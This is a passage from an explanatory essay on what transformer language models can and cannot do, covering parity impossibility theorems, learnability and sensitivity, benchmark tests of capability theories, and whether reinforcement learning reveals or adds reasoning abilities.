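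These accounts disagree even though we have stipulated exactly how the model behaves. Some of the disagreement is about words, since "can add" might mean adding in some language or in any language a user chooses. But the question about representations is empirical, because an experiment could show whether the network works out the sum in French.

### What survives if the skeptics are right

Suppose there is no fact about what a network knows beyond how it behaves under various conditions. Firestone's method of removing an obstacle and testing again would still work, because it only compares performances. We could still find out that translating the question fixes the French errors, and a developer could add a translation step. Claims about architectural limits would also be unaffected, since they concern what any setting of the weights could compute. Even the finding by He and colleagues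 would remain useful as evidence that training changed one measurement much more than another.

If this view is right, we could no longer say that the imagined model "really" knows how to add and that its French errors are noise. We also couldn't expect it to add in German just because it adds in English, or to apply a concept just because it can define that concept.

With people, such expectations are often right. Someone who can add in English can add in French after learning a little French, without relearning addition. We could test the imagined model by training it on French text that contains no arithmetic. If it then added correctly in French, and a copy that had never learned to add in English did not, we could reasonably say that the same ability produced its answers in both languages.

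## What impossibility theorems say about trained models

An impossibility proof can be stronger evidence of an architectural limit than a test, because it can cover every network that anyone could train with a given design, while a test shows only how one trained network behaved. But the proof applies only to networks that fit its assumptions, and even a network that fails as predicted may fail for another reason.

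Both problems show up in the simple task of computing parity. The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The string 10110 has three ones, so its parity is 1, and flipping any single bit changes the parity to 0. A child can work out parity by turning over a card each time they see a 1 and checking which side is up at the end. Researchers have been proving theorems about neural networks and parity for more than fifty years.

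### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* was about networks with one layer of adjustable weights. In the simplest case, a single unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold t. With weights a and b, computing the parity of two bits would require all of these:

- for 00, 0 ≤ t
- for 10, a > t
- for 01, b > t
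- for 11, a + b ≤ t

Adding the two middle lines gives a + b > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last line. No weights will work, however long anyone trains the unit.

The book's main result on parity covered a more general class of networks. Each detector in the first layer could compute any function of its input bits, and a final unit compared a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs with a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that such a network can compute the parity of n bits only if at least one detector receives all n of them.

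To see why, suppose no detector looks at more than m bits. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so the vote averaged over all orderings is still on the correct side of the threshold. This average depends only on k, the number of ones, and is a polynomial in k of degree at most m. As k goes from 0 to n, the average must cross the threshold n times, because the right answer changes at every step. A polynomial of degree m can cross a given level at most m times, so m must be at least n.

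Many readers thought Minsky and Papert's book had shown the limits of neural networks in general. Minsky and Papert suspected that networks with more trainable layers would be no better, but they hadn't proved it. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) describe a counterexample that David Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986, a network that computes whether the number of ones in a string is odd. For four bits, it has a middle layer of four units. The first turns on if the string contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on. The output unit adds the first and third and subtracts the second and fourth. For 1011, which has three ones, that gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, and for 1001 it gives 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0. Rumelhart's team also showed that training could find a solution from random starting weights.

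This network doesn't contradict the theorem, because every unit in its middle layer receives all the bits as input. The theorem is about a different design, and it was a mistake to apply it to this one.

### Hard attention, soft attention and precision

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no transformer with hard attention can compute parity at every input length. In hard attention, each attention head (one of several attention mechanisms in a layer) uses only the position with the highest score.

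Hahn's proof shows that someone who knows a network's weights can fix a small share of the input bits so that they attract the heads' attention whatever the other bits are. Doing this layer by layer leaves an output that depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with the length of the string. In a long enough string, at least one unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity, so the network gets one of the two strings wrong.

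Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention. If the rest of the network is sufficiently smooth, changing one bit of a string of length n changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. On long strings, the network must therefore give almost the same probability to a string and to the same string with one bit flipped, even though the two have opposite parity. This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, because a network that gave every right answer a probability of 0.5001 would still classify every string correctly. In the abstract, Hahn describes both results as showing what attention "cannot model", so readers can easily miss the difference.

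Chiang and Cholak showed the difference by choosing the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand. Its first layer averages the bits, which gives k/n, and uses this to pick out the position numbered k. Its second layer checks whether that position is odd or even, using the numbers that mark each position. The transformer was right on every string they tried, up to length 1,000, but it was barely confident, as Hahn's result predicts. For an input of 100 tokens, their formula gives the right answer a probability of at most about 0.50005.

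They then removed this weakness with layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread and so can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Hahn's smoothness assumption rules out layer normalization in its original form. But programmers normally add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and with that constant the model's confidence still falls as strings get longer, though more slowly.

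The other well-known theorem, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, compares transformers with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or threshold gates, which turn on when enough of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can do anything a transformer can do in one forward pass. Roughly, this is because attention needs only sums and divisions, which threshold circuits can compute in a few layers. The theorem assumes that the transformer has the same number of layers at every input length n, and that the numbers inside it have about log n bits of precision.

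This theorem doesn't rule out parity, since Rumelhart's network is itself a two-layer threshold circuit. Ruling out parity requires a different assumption about precision. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) cites a proof that if precision stays fixed and the network rounds every operation, transformers fall within AC⁰, the same kind of circuit without threshold gates. Researchers proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't compute parity. So whether parity is ruled out depends on whether precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is only about 20 bits for a million tokens.

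No actual model matches either assumption exactly, because every model has fixed precision and a maximum input length. At any single length, a big enough network could store all the answers. These theorems are about one network handling every length, and they usually don't give the length at which a particular model must start to fail.

If a standard conjecture is true, the circuit bound rules out some tasks. For example, no transformer with a fixed number of layers would be able to keep track of five objects through arbitrarily long series of rearrangements in a single pass.

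*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reads too much into these upper bounds when it concludes that transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot add numbers with several digits. Addition is in AC⁰, the smaller of the two classes, so neither bound excludes it. Transformers may still be bad at addition, but we would need other evidence to show it.

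### Parity one bit at a time

All these results are about a single forward pass. A model that can write intermediate steps can keep a running parity, as a child does with the card. If xᵢ is the i-th bit and tᵢ is the parity of the first i bits, then

t₀ = 0, and tᵢ = xᵢ XOR tᵢ₋₁

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. For 101101, the model would write 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The last of these is the answer, because the string has four ones. A string of a thousand bits takes a thousand steps, but each step needs only the next bit and the last thing the model wrote.

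Yuan and colleagues summarize the main theoretical results on how much such steps can add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is modest. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can recognize every regular language, that is, any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading left to right. Parity is one of the simplest, since it needs only two states. With T steps, a transformer can also simulate any circuit with T gates. With no limit on steps, it can compute anything a computer can, given suitable weights.

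*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that some problems require a minimum number of chain-of-thought steps from models with hard attention. A model that stops too early could therefore fail because of a real limit, even though it was allowed to write out intermediate steps.

An impossibility theorem about one pass therefore has little bearing on a reasoning model that can write as much as it needs. But the positive results prove only that some weights would carry out the steps correctly, not that a trained model has those weights.

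### Why training can miss a solution that exists

Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that computes parity, which shows that the architecture can express it, at least with their position markers and enough precision. Like others before them, they failed to train transformers to do the same. Learnability is a separate question from expressivity, and the main theory is that parity is hard to learn because the answer depends so much on individual bits.

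The average sensitivity of a function f on strings of n bits is

asₙ(f) = average, over all 2ⁿ strings x, of the number of bits whose flip changes f(x)

Flipping any bit in a string of n bits changes its parity, so the average sensitivity of parity is n, the highest possible. Majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are ones, is much less sensitive. With three bits, no single flip changes the majority of 000 or 111. For each of the other six strings, two of the three possible flips change it. The average is (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5, compared with 3 for parity. The gap grows with length, because a single flip changes the majority only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. With 101 bits, the average sensitivity of majority is about 8, while that of parity is 101.

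*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) argues that this difference explains what transformers learn easily. Attention averages over positions, so one bit among n has little effect on the result. If every bit must be able to reverse the answer, the network has to amplify small differences enormously, using either large weights or layer normalization. This also amplifies small errors in the weights, so changing the weights slightly makes the answer wrong.

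They prove a version of this for very long inputs. Suppose a network outputs +1 or −1 and someone changes its weights slightly in a random direction. As n grows, the average squared change in the output is at least

asₙ(f)/n − (a term that is tiny for wide networks)

For parity, asₙ(f)/n is 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority, the ratio shrinks toward 0 as n grows, so the theorem gives no reason to expect difficulty.

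If each setting of the weights is a point on a map and the training loss is the height of the ground there, a solution for majority can lie in a broad valley, while a solution for parity lies at the bottom of a narrow shaft. Gradient descent moves downhill and can easily miss the shaft. The shaft's narrowness also explains why success on short strings often doesn't carry over to long ones. Weights that are almost right may be good enough for 20 bits, but at some greater length the remaining error makes the answer wrong.

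Hahn and Rofin checked this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. In networks that had learned parity, a small change to the weights did more damage the longer the strings were. In networks that had learned majority, the damage increased little with length. At 25 bits, the solution became fragile just as the penalty suddenly dropped during training. With a running parity, the solutions stayed robust even at around 300 bits, because each step depends on only two bits.

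The theory has some important gaps, most of which Hahn and Rofin acknowledge. It applies in the limit of long inputs and describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. It also covers encoders, in which every position can draw on every other, unlike in most language models. Hahn and Rofin discarded training runs that didn't succeed, so their results don't show how often training fails.

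Parity therefore seems to be a learning barrier for transformers, not an architectural limit. But Hahn and Rofin point out that recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one bit to the next, learn parity easily and still get it right on longer strings. A critic could fairly say that the transformer's design makes parity much harder to learn than it needs to be.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

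Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do with how transformers performed on 19 tasks. They worked out whether each theory predicts that a task will be easy or hard, proving new results where nobody had yet worked this out. The tasks included parity, majority, binary addition, looking up an item by its position, matching brackets and checking whether a path connects two points in a network.

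They ran three kinds of experiment:

- Learning. They trained small transformers with four layers on strings of one size and tested them on the same size, from 8 to 256. Training sets had between 256 and 65,536 examples, and they repeated each setup five times.
- Longer inputs. They trained transformers on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and method for marking positions.
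- Language models. They gave five existing models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning turned off. Sizes went up to 128.

A task counted as easy if the best run or model scored at least 90% at the largest size, with scores on most tasks adjusted for guessing. Counting the best run is the right way to test a claim of impossibility, but the easy and hard labels leave out a lot of detail. For example, the small transformers matched brackets with unlimited nesting at sizes up to 64, but the task counted as hard because they failed at 128 and 256.

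The table shows how often each theory matched the results. The last row, calculated from the published results, shows the score for predicting "hard" every time.

| Theory | Main idea | Parity | Learning (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention to earlier positions only | Hard | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | Hard attention, compared with circuits | Hard | 12 | 8 | 8 |
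| TC⁰ | Soft attention, compared with threshold circuits | Easy | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier positions | Hard | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Positions as computers exchanging messages | Easy | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Little information can pass from earlier text to later text | Easy | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Functions that depend on many bits are hard to learn | Hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
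| "Hard" every time | None | Hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best overall, but for language models without reasoning, always predicting failure did better than any theory that covered all the tasks. The comparison is unfair to TC⁰, because its "easy" means only that the circuit bound doesn't rule a task out, and the two tasks it predicted to be hard in the learning experiment were hard. Altabaa and colleagues found more generally that predictions of "hard" were much more accurate than predictions of "easy". This makes sense, because training may not find weights that solve a task even when they exist.

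Theories have also wrongly predicted that some tasks would be hard. Theories based on hard attention imply that transformers can't compute majority, because a head that looks at only one position can't count. Small transformers learned majority anyway, and solved it on strings eight times longer than any they had trained on. C-RASP can express counting but not a search for matching content, so the prediction from C-RASP was that transformers would fail to find the last occurrence of a symbol and report what came next, but small transformers learned that task too.

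Parity was hard in all three experiments, as four of the theories had predicted. The small transformers received one token per bit, so the tokenizer did not obscure any of the bits. Even with eight-bit strings and the largest training set, the five runs scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on a sample of their own training examples, where guessing would score about 50%.

There are only 2⁸ = 256 strings of eight bits, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each string about 256 times. The network had therefore already trained on the test strings, and with roughly three million weights it could have scored 100% by memorizing 256 answers. The predictions based on star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP that parity would be hard were correct. But the usual reason for them, that no single transformer of a certain kind can handle every length, can't explain a failure to fit 256 distinct strings.

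Altabaa and colleagues think sensitivity comes closest to explaining the failure, which they attribute to learning and optimization. That seems likely, but Hahn and Rofin's theorem is about very long inputs, and eight bits is short. Hahn and Rofin's own transformers also fit parity on strings of up to 30 bits, including 39 successful runs at 25 bits. Those transformers were encoders, with a different way of marking positions and a different training penalty, and we don't know which of these differences mattered. The failure at eight bits therefore shows that one training procedure didn't work, not that transformers can't learn parity.

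Other results also suggest that some failures come from learning rather than the architecture. Small transformers failed to learn to tell whether a particular connection appeared in a list when the training data labeled only the final answer. They mostly succeeded when the question came before the list and the data also labeled whether each connection was the right one. On binary addition, results varied widely between runs and improved with more data, which wouldn't happen if the architecture made the task impossible.

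The language models failed on some tasks that the much smaller transformers had learned. Without reasoning, none could reliably identify the majority value among 128 bits or report the item at a given position in a list of 128. If these models are ordinary transformers, as researchers believe, their architecture can't explain these failures, since four-layer transformers learned both tasks on inputs twice as long. Their tokenizers or training are more likely causes.

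When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at medium effort on the same prompts, it solved most of the tasks at sizes up to 128, including parity. It also solved the two path-finding tasks, which every applicable theory had predicted to be hard. The theories are about a single pass, so this result doesn't refute them. GPT-5 still failed on brackets, binary addition, and a three-position version of the lookup task. Altabaa and colleagues think the answer format probably caused the bracket failures, since it required a list of every legal next symbol at every point. On addition, between 3% and 25% of the answers ran out of tokens, depending on the format, but excluding them wouldn't have changed the grade.

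### How many texts can a transformer write?

A newer kind of theorem applies even when a model can write any number of steps. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, count how many different texts a transformer could produce if it always picked the most probable token. The same prompt then always produces the same text, so the number of different texts can't exceed the number of prompts the network can distinguish.

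Their prompts are lists of numbers fed directly into the network, which needn't correspond to any words. Suppose the prompt has m positions with d numbers each, the numbers lie within a radius r, and the network can't distinguish numbers that differ by less than ε. Then

number of different texts ≤ (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible texts of length n. Once n is large enough, there are more texts than prompts the network can distinguish, so it can't produce every text. This threshold is proportional to m, and beyond it the share of texts the network can produce shrinks exponentially.

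To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of several small models and searched for prompts that would make them write a chosen text exactly. For each prompt length, success stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. That text length was almost exactly proportional to the prompt length. The basic formula overestimated it by a factor of about 8 to 20, depending on the model. More realistic assumptions about which numbers the networks use reduced the factor to about 5 to 11.

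The limit on how many different texts a fixed network can produce is real, and the experiments support it well. But it has little to do with failures on easy tasks. Parity has only two possible answers, so this limit can't explain why a model gets it wrong. The limit also applies beyond transformers. There are only Vᵐ ordinary prompts of m tokens, so no program that always gives the same response to the same prompt can produce every possible text longer than m tokens. Meyer and colleagues say that their bounds apply to any architecture with limited precision and bounded internal numbers. Choosing tokens at random, as chatbots often do, lets a model write texts it would never produce otherwise, though no such text can have a probability above one half.

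Meyer and colleagues also prove that the total number of texts is finite even if prompts can be of any length. This proof needs a further assumption, roughly that the network can't distinguish two prompts if their positions contain nearly the same mix of numbers. They connect this result to copying. Models that they trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly beyond some greater length.

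The theorem is a poor explanation for those copying failures. It applies only to texts longer than about (1 + 4r/ε)^d tokens, multiplied by a smaller factor, and guarantees that a model can't produce some of them. If 1 + 4r/ε were only 2 and d were 500, that length would be more than 10¹⁴⁰ tokens. The true limit could be much lower, but Meyer and colleagues didn't test how close the formula comes to it. A more ordinary explanation is that the models learned a way of copying that worked only near the lengths in their training data.

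### Questions to ask of a theorem

When someone cites a theorem as proof that language models can't do something, these questions help to establish what it proves:

- Which networks does it cover? A result about hard attention may not hold for soft attention, and a result that assumes smoothness may not hold with layer normalization.
- What does it assume about precision and input length? If it only says that a network must fail at some length, that length may be far beyond anything a user would type.
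- Can the model write intermediate steps or use tools? If so, a theorem about one forward pass applies only to each separate pass.
- Does the theorem cover all possible weights? Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that text prompts of reasonable length can't make a transformer with fixed weights solve every task. This limits what prompting can do, but further training could still help.
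- Does it rule the task out, or just not rule it in? Being outside TC⁰ is bad news for a single pass, but being inside it is no guarantee of success. If the task is outside only because of a conjecture, so is the limit.
- Does the failure look the way the theorem implies? A limit that appears only as inputs grow can't explain errors on eight bits. If the same architecture succeeds at the same size after different training, the theorem wasn't the reason for the failure, even if it correctly predicted one.

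## Whether a fix reveals an ability or adds one

If a model succeeds at a task after more training, its architecture wasn't what stopped it before. But we still don't know whether the training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. If the model already had the ability, its earlier failure was a performance error.

Teachers have the same difficulty when a pupil solves an equation after a hint. "Take your time" can't have taught the pupil any algebra, but "subtract 3 from both sides" might have.

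### How much of the task a fix supplies

The more information about the task a fix contains, the less a success tells us about what the model could do before. From least information to most, the common fixes are:

- More attempts or more computation, such as the extra updates that helped Huginn. These contain nothing about the task.
- A general instruction, such as "let's think step by step". The wording is the same whatever the question.
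- Worked examples in the prompt, like those that helped language models with nested clauses. They show what kind of answer the tester wants, and they may also show the method.
- Light fine-tuning, which is further training on a few examples or with very small changes to the weights.
- Training on a large set of solutions to the same kind of problem, which could teach the whole task.

A general instruction can't have taught the task. Suppose that adding "let's think step by step" helps a model work out that 17 × 24 is 408, and also helps it find the right train in a question about train times. The same words help with both questions, so they can't contain the answer or the method for either. The weights also haven't changed, so apart from what is in the question, everything the model used must have come from its earlier training.

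This argument has two limits. A success shows what the model can do when it has room to write out its work, but not what it can do in one forward pass. The argument also requires the instruction to be general. Someone who tries a thousand wordings and keeps the one that scores best has used the test's answers to choose it. That choice can carry about 10 bits of information about those answers (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), which is enough to matter on a short test with yes-or-no questions.

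### Thinking step by step

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solved more problems when the prompt contained worked examples with the steps written out. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". Millière and Rathkopf report that this sentence substantially improved performance, and that later studies of models' internal workings found that the models used the written steps to put together an answer. Kojima's result is better evidence that the models could already work through such problems, because Wei's examples might have taught them a method and Kojima's sentence couldn't have.

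Marcus suspected that the benefit would depend on the kind of problem, and asked Davis to look into it. On Davis's first try, GPT-3 answered that a dead cow would be alive again in nine months, and included a few hours for the burial.

One example can't show how often the instruction fails, but this one suggests that it doesn't prompt a model to check the question's premise. GPT-3 put its steps in a sensible order, but it followed the question's false implication that the cow would live again, and more room to write didn't correct that. Asking for steps may have made this mistake more likely by suggesting that there was a schedule to work out. GPT-3 might still have been able to answer that dead cows stay dead, and a direct question would have been a better way to find out.

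Davis also noticed a problem with how Alexander had measured GPT-3's progress. Alexander retested only the questions that the older version had got wrong, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes. The same error can make even a useless fix look good. If a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time at random, it will fail about 50 of them. It will then get about 25 of those 50 right on a retest, even if the fix did nothing.

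### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as revealing an ability or adding one. Nobody shows the model a solution, and training depends only on whether its own attempts were right. Each mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, but a training run can involve hundreds of thousands of them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this training mostly makes a model produce more often the solutions it could already produce occasionally. Their evidence is a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

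probability of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If reinforcement learning raised the chance per attempt to 50%, the chance of success within 256 attempts would rise only from 92% to nearly 100%.

Yue's team compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, on problems in math, programming and visual reasoning. The models with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt. But when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, the base models overtook them. On one set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

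Training can raise a model's success on the first attempt while lowering its success within many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. With 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, average success on the first attempt rises from 6% to 45%, while average success within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Something like this happened in one of the training runs by Yue and colleagues, where first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while success within 256 attempts fell.

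A model trained instead by distillation, on a stronger model's written solutions, stayed well above its base model even with many attempts. This fits the order of fixes, since distillation supplies whole solutions.

### When a model can guess

Success in at least one of many attempts is a misleading measure of ability when the answer is easy to guess. Parity is a yes-or-no question, so a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time.

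Harder tests reduce the problem without removing it. The AIME, a math competition that researchers often use as a test, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A model choosing among them at random would find the right answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Guessing could also favor base models, because their answers vary more and so are more often correct by luck than those of a trained model that keeps repeating one wrong answer.

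Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems from a grade-school math set and for 5 of 6 from the AIME, leaving out an ambiguous case. The results were similar in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. So guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, although they read the reasoning for only a few problems.

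Even if lucky guesses are ruled out, it's unclear whether a 1% success rate should count as having the ability. The model is of little use unless something can pick out the one good attempt in a hundred. But 1% is far better than chance. If a solution takes 200 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, picking tokens at random would produce that solution with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The base model clearly has much of what the task requires but lacks reliability.

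### What happens when every attempt fails

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't learn from a problem that the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why, using a common method that compares attempts within a group. If rᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the method adjusts the probability of attempt i in proportion to

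(rᵢ − average of r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group + a tiny constant)

If every attempt in a group fails, every reward is 0 and the rewards don't change the model. When each attempt has a 0.01 chance of success, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. When the chance is 0.00001, only one group in 12,500 does.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this with partial credit and longer training. Their puzzles came from an old computer game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept only robots whose tape contained a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The model had to write its solution in a programming language the researchers had invented, so it couldn't have seen any examples in pretraining.

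The base model, with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers then rewarded programs for each test they passed, and later rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed. Then the success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%.

With no successes in 12,800 attempts, the base model's average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Training took the model from almost never solving this kind of puzzle to almost always solving it. The initial rate may not have been zero, so a defender of Yue's view could say that training made a very rare solution common, but that description seems strained. Partial credit supplied some information about the task, though no solutions. It failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the success rate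 stayed at zero throughout.

### New combinations of old skills

A model may have all the skills that a solution needs and still be unable to combine them. In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught models the functions f and g, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them f(g(x)), a combination the models had never seen. But in *Select and Improve*, by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), a model learned to solve chains of three to five small arithmetic problems only if it had already seen solutions to chains of two. Without those solutions, it didn't improve, even though it could solve the problems separately.

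*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. They turn 47105 into 71054 and then 01054 when applied in that order. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but never solved a held-out problem that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts.

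After the same reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved nothing. The third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48%. Before training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so it had a few successes to learn from. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) had similarly found gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were hard for the model but not out of reach.

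Reinforcement learning seems much worse at supplying a missing method. Krishnamurthy's team also taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve arithmetic problems by applying the operations in order. In some problems, the model was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easier to do by undoing the operations from the end. On the longer problems of this kind, it scored 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after, while guessing among the 11 possible answers would score about 9%. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a model trained on both methods from 47.0% to 95.7% on all the longer problems, mostly by teaching it which method suited which problem.

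*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on sub-tasks the model can already solve creates new composite abilities. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as new. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. The whole solution then succeeds about 0.08% of the time (0.7²⁰), and the model has an 18% chance of finding it within 256 attempts. If training raises each step to 98%, the whole solution succeeds about 67% of the time, and success within 256 attempts is practically certain. A problem that looked out of reach becomes easy, although the model could already do every step. So a higher success rate over many attempts doesn't show that the model learned a new kind of reasoning. Training can also teach the model something useful without raising that rate.

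A little outside help can also extend what reinforcement learning achieves. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned five models, each on 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve, using solutions written by a teacher model. They then applied reinforcement learning, and went through both steps three times. On average, the rate of success within 256 attempts ended up 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Because the teacher's solutions, though few, supplied what the models' own attempts lacked, this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone would have done the same.

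### Steering a base model

Researchers can also look inside a network to see what training changed. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models reason like their trained versions without changing any weights. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' chains of thought into 5 to 15 types, which could include checking a result or going back to correct a mistake. For each type, they found a list of numbers that pushed the base model toward that kind of reasoning when added to its internal state.

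The base model then wrote the answers while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's internal state determined which list to add. This steering raised the score of a base model with 32 billion weights on grade-school math problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the 97.2% scored by the version trained with reinforcement learning. Across four such pairs and three sets of problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models. It closed only 11% of the gap for reasoning models that had trained on demonstrations of reasoning.

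This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Adding random numbers instead made the base models worse, so the improvement depended on which numbers were added. But the base models had a lot of help. Venhoff and colleagues used the reasoning model to decide when and how to steer them, and had fitted the lists of numbers to its choice of tokens. For the two larger pairs, steering also closed only about 50% to 60% of the gap on the harder problems. The rest of the gap may come from abilities that training added, or from abilities the base models already had that the method failed to bring out.

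Other studies of networks' internals disagree with each other. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improved behavior by changing the final output probabilities, not the network's internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose scores for involvement in reasoning started near zero and rose during training. It describes the reasoning behaviors behind them as apparently built from scratch. But a score near zero could also mean that the feature already existed but the network used it for something else.

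### Three ways to tell

One test is how little data the fix needs. If a few examples are enough for a task that normally takes thousands to learn, most of the ability was probably there already. Venhoff and colleagues cite work in which a single well-chosen training example markedly improved a model's reasoning. They also cite a study that recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance with a minimal change to each weight matrix, one made from a single column and a single row of numbers. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, that means 8,000 new numbers instead of 16 million. (Safety testers also use light fine-tuning, to look for dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out.)

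We can check this test on Qu's models, because we know what each had learned. Models that had already learned both operations began to solve new mixed problems after 100 examples, and reinforcement learning then raised their scores to between 31% and 98%. Models that had learned only one of the operations solved nothing after the same training, and needed 300 examples to make any progress. So the amount of data needed did reflect what the models had already learned, at least in small models on a toy task. However, a small amount of data can also teach a simple rule, so the right comparison is with a model that we know lacks the ability.

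Another test is whether the improvement carries over to cases unlike those in the fix. Sun's team trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After learning to handle a moving box and gravity separately, it solved 60% to 70% of problems in several new combinations of such features, up from almost none before training. But it still failed when a problem required a different idea, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path forever. *OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer in math, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually couldn't combine them. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join two pieces of code without a new strategy.

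Transfer alone can't show whether a fix revealed an ability or added one, since a model might also learn a general ability from scratch. It is more informative when considered alongside the amount of data used in the fix. If ten examples about bouncing balls also improved a model's answers about planetary orbits, the examples couldn't have contained everything the model needed, and the rest must have come from earlier training.

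The most direct test is to look for the mechanism before applying the fix. In small networks that learn modular addition, researchers were able to identify the general method while memorized answers were still hiding it. In a larger model, they could look for a mechanism that seems to do the task, disable it, and then apply the fix. If the fix needs far more data than it does with the mechanism intact, it probably relies on that mechanism.

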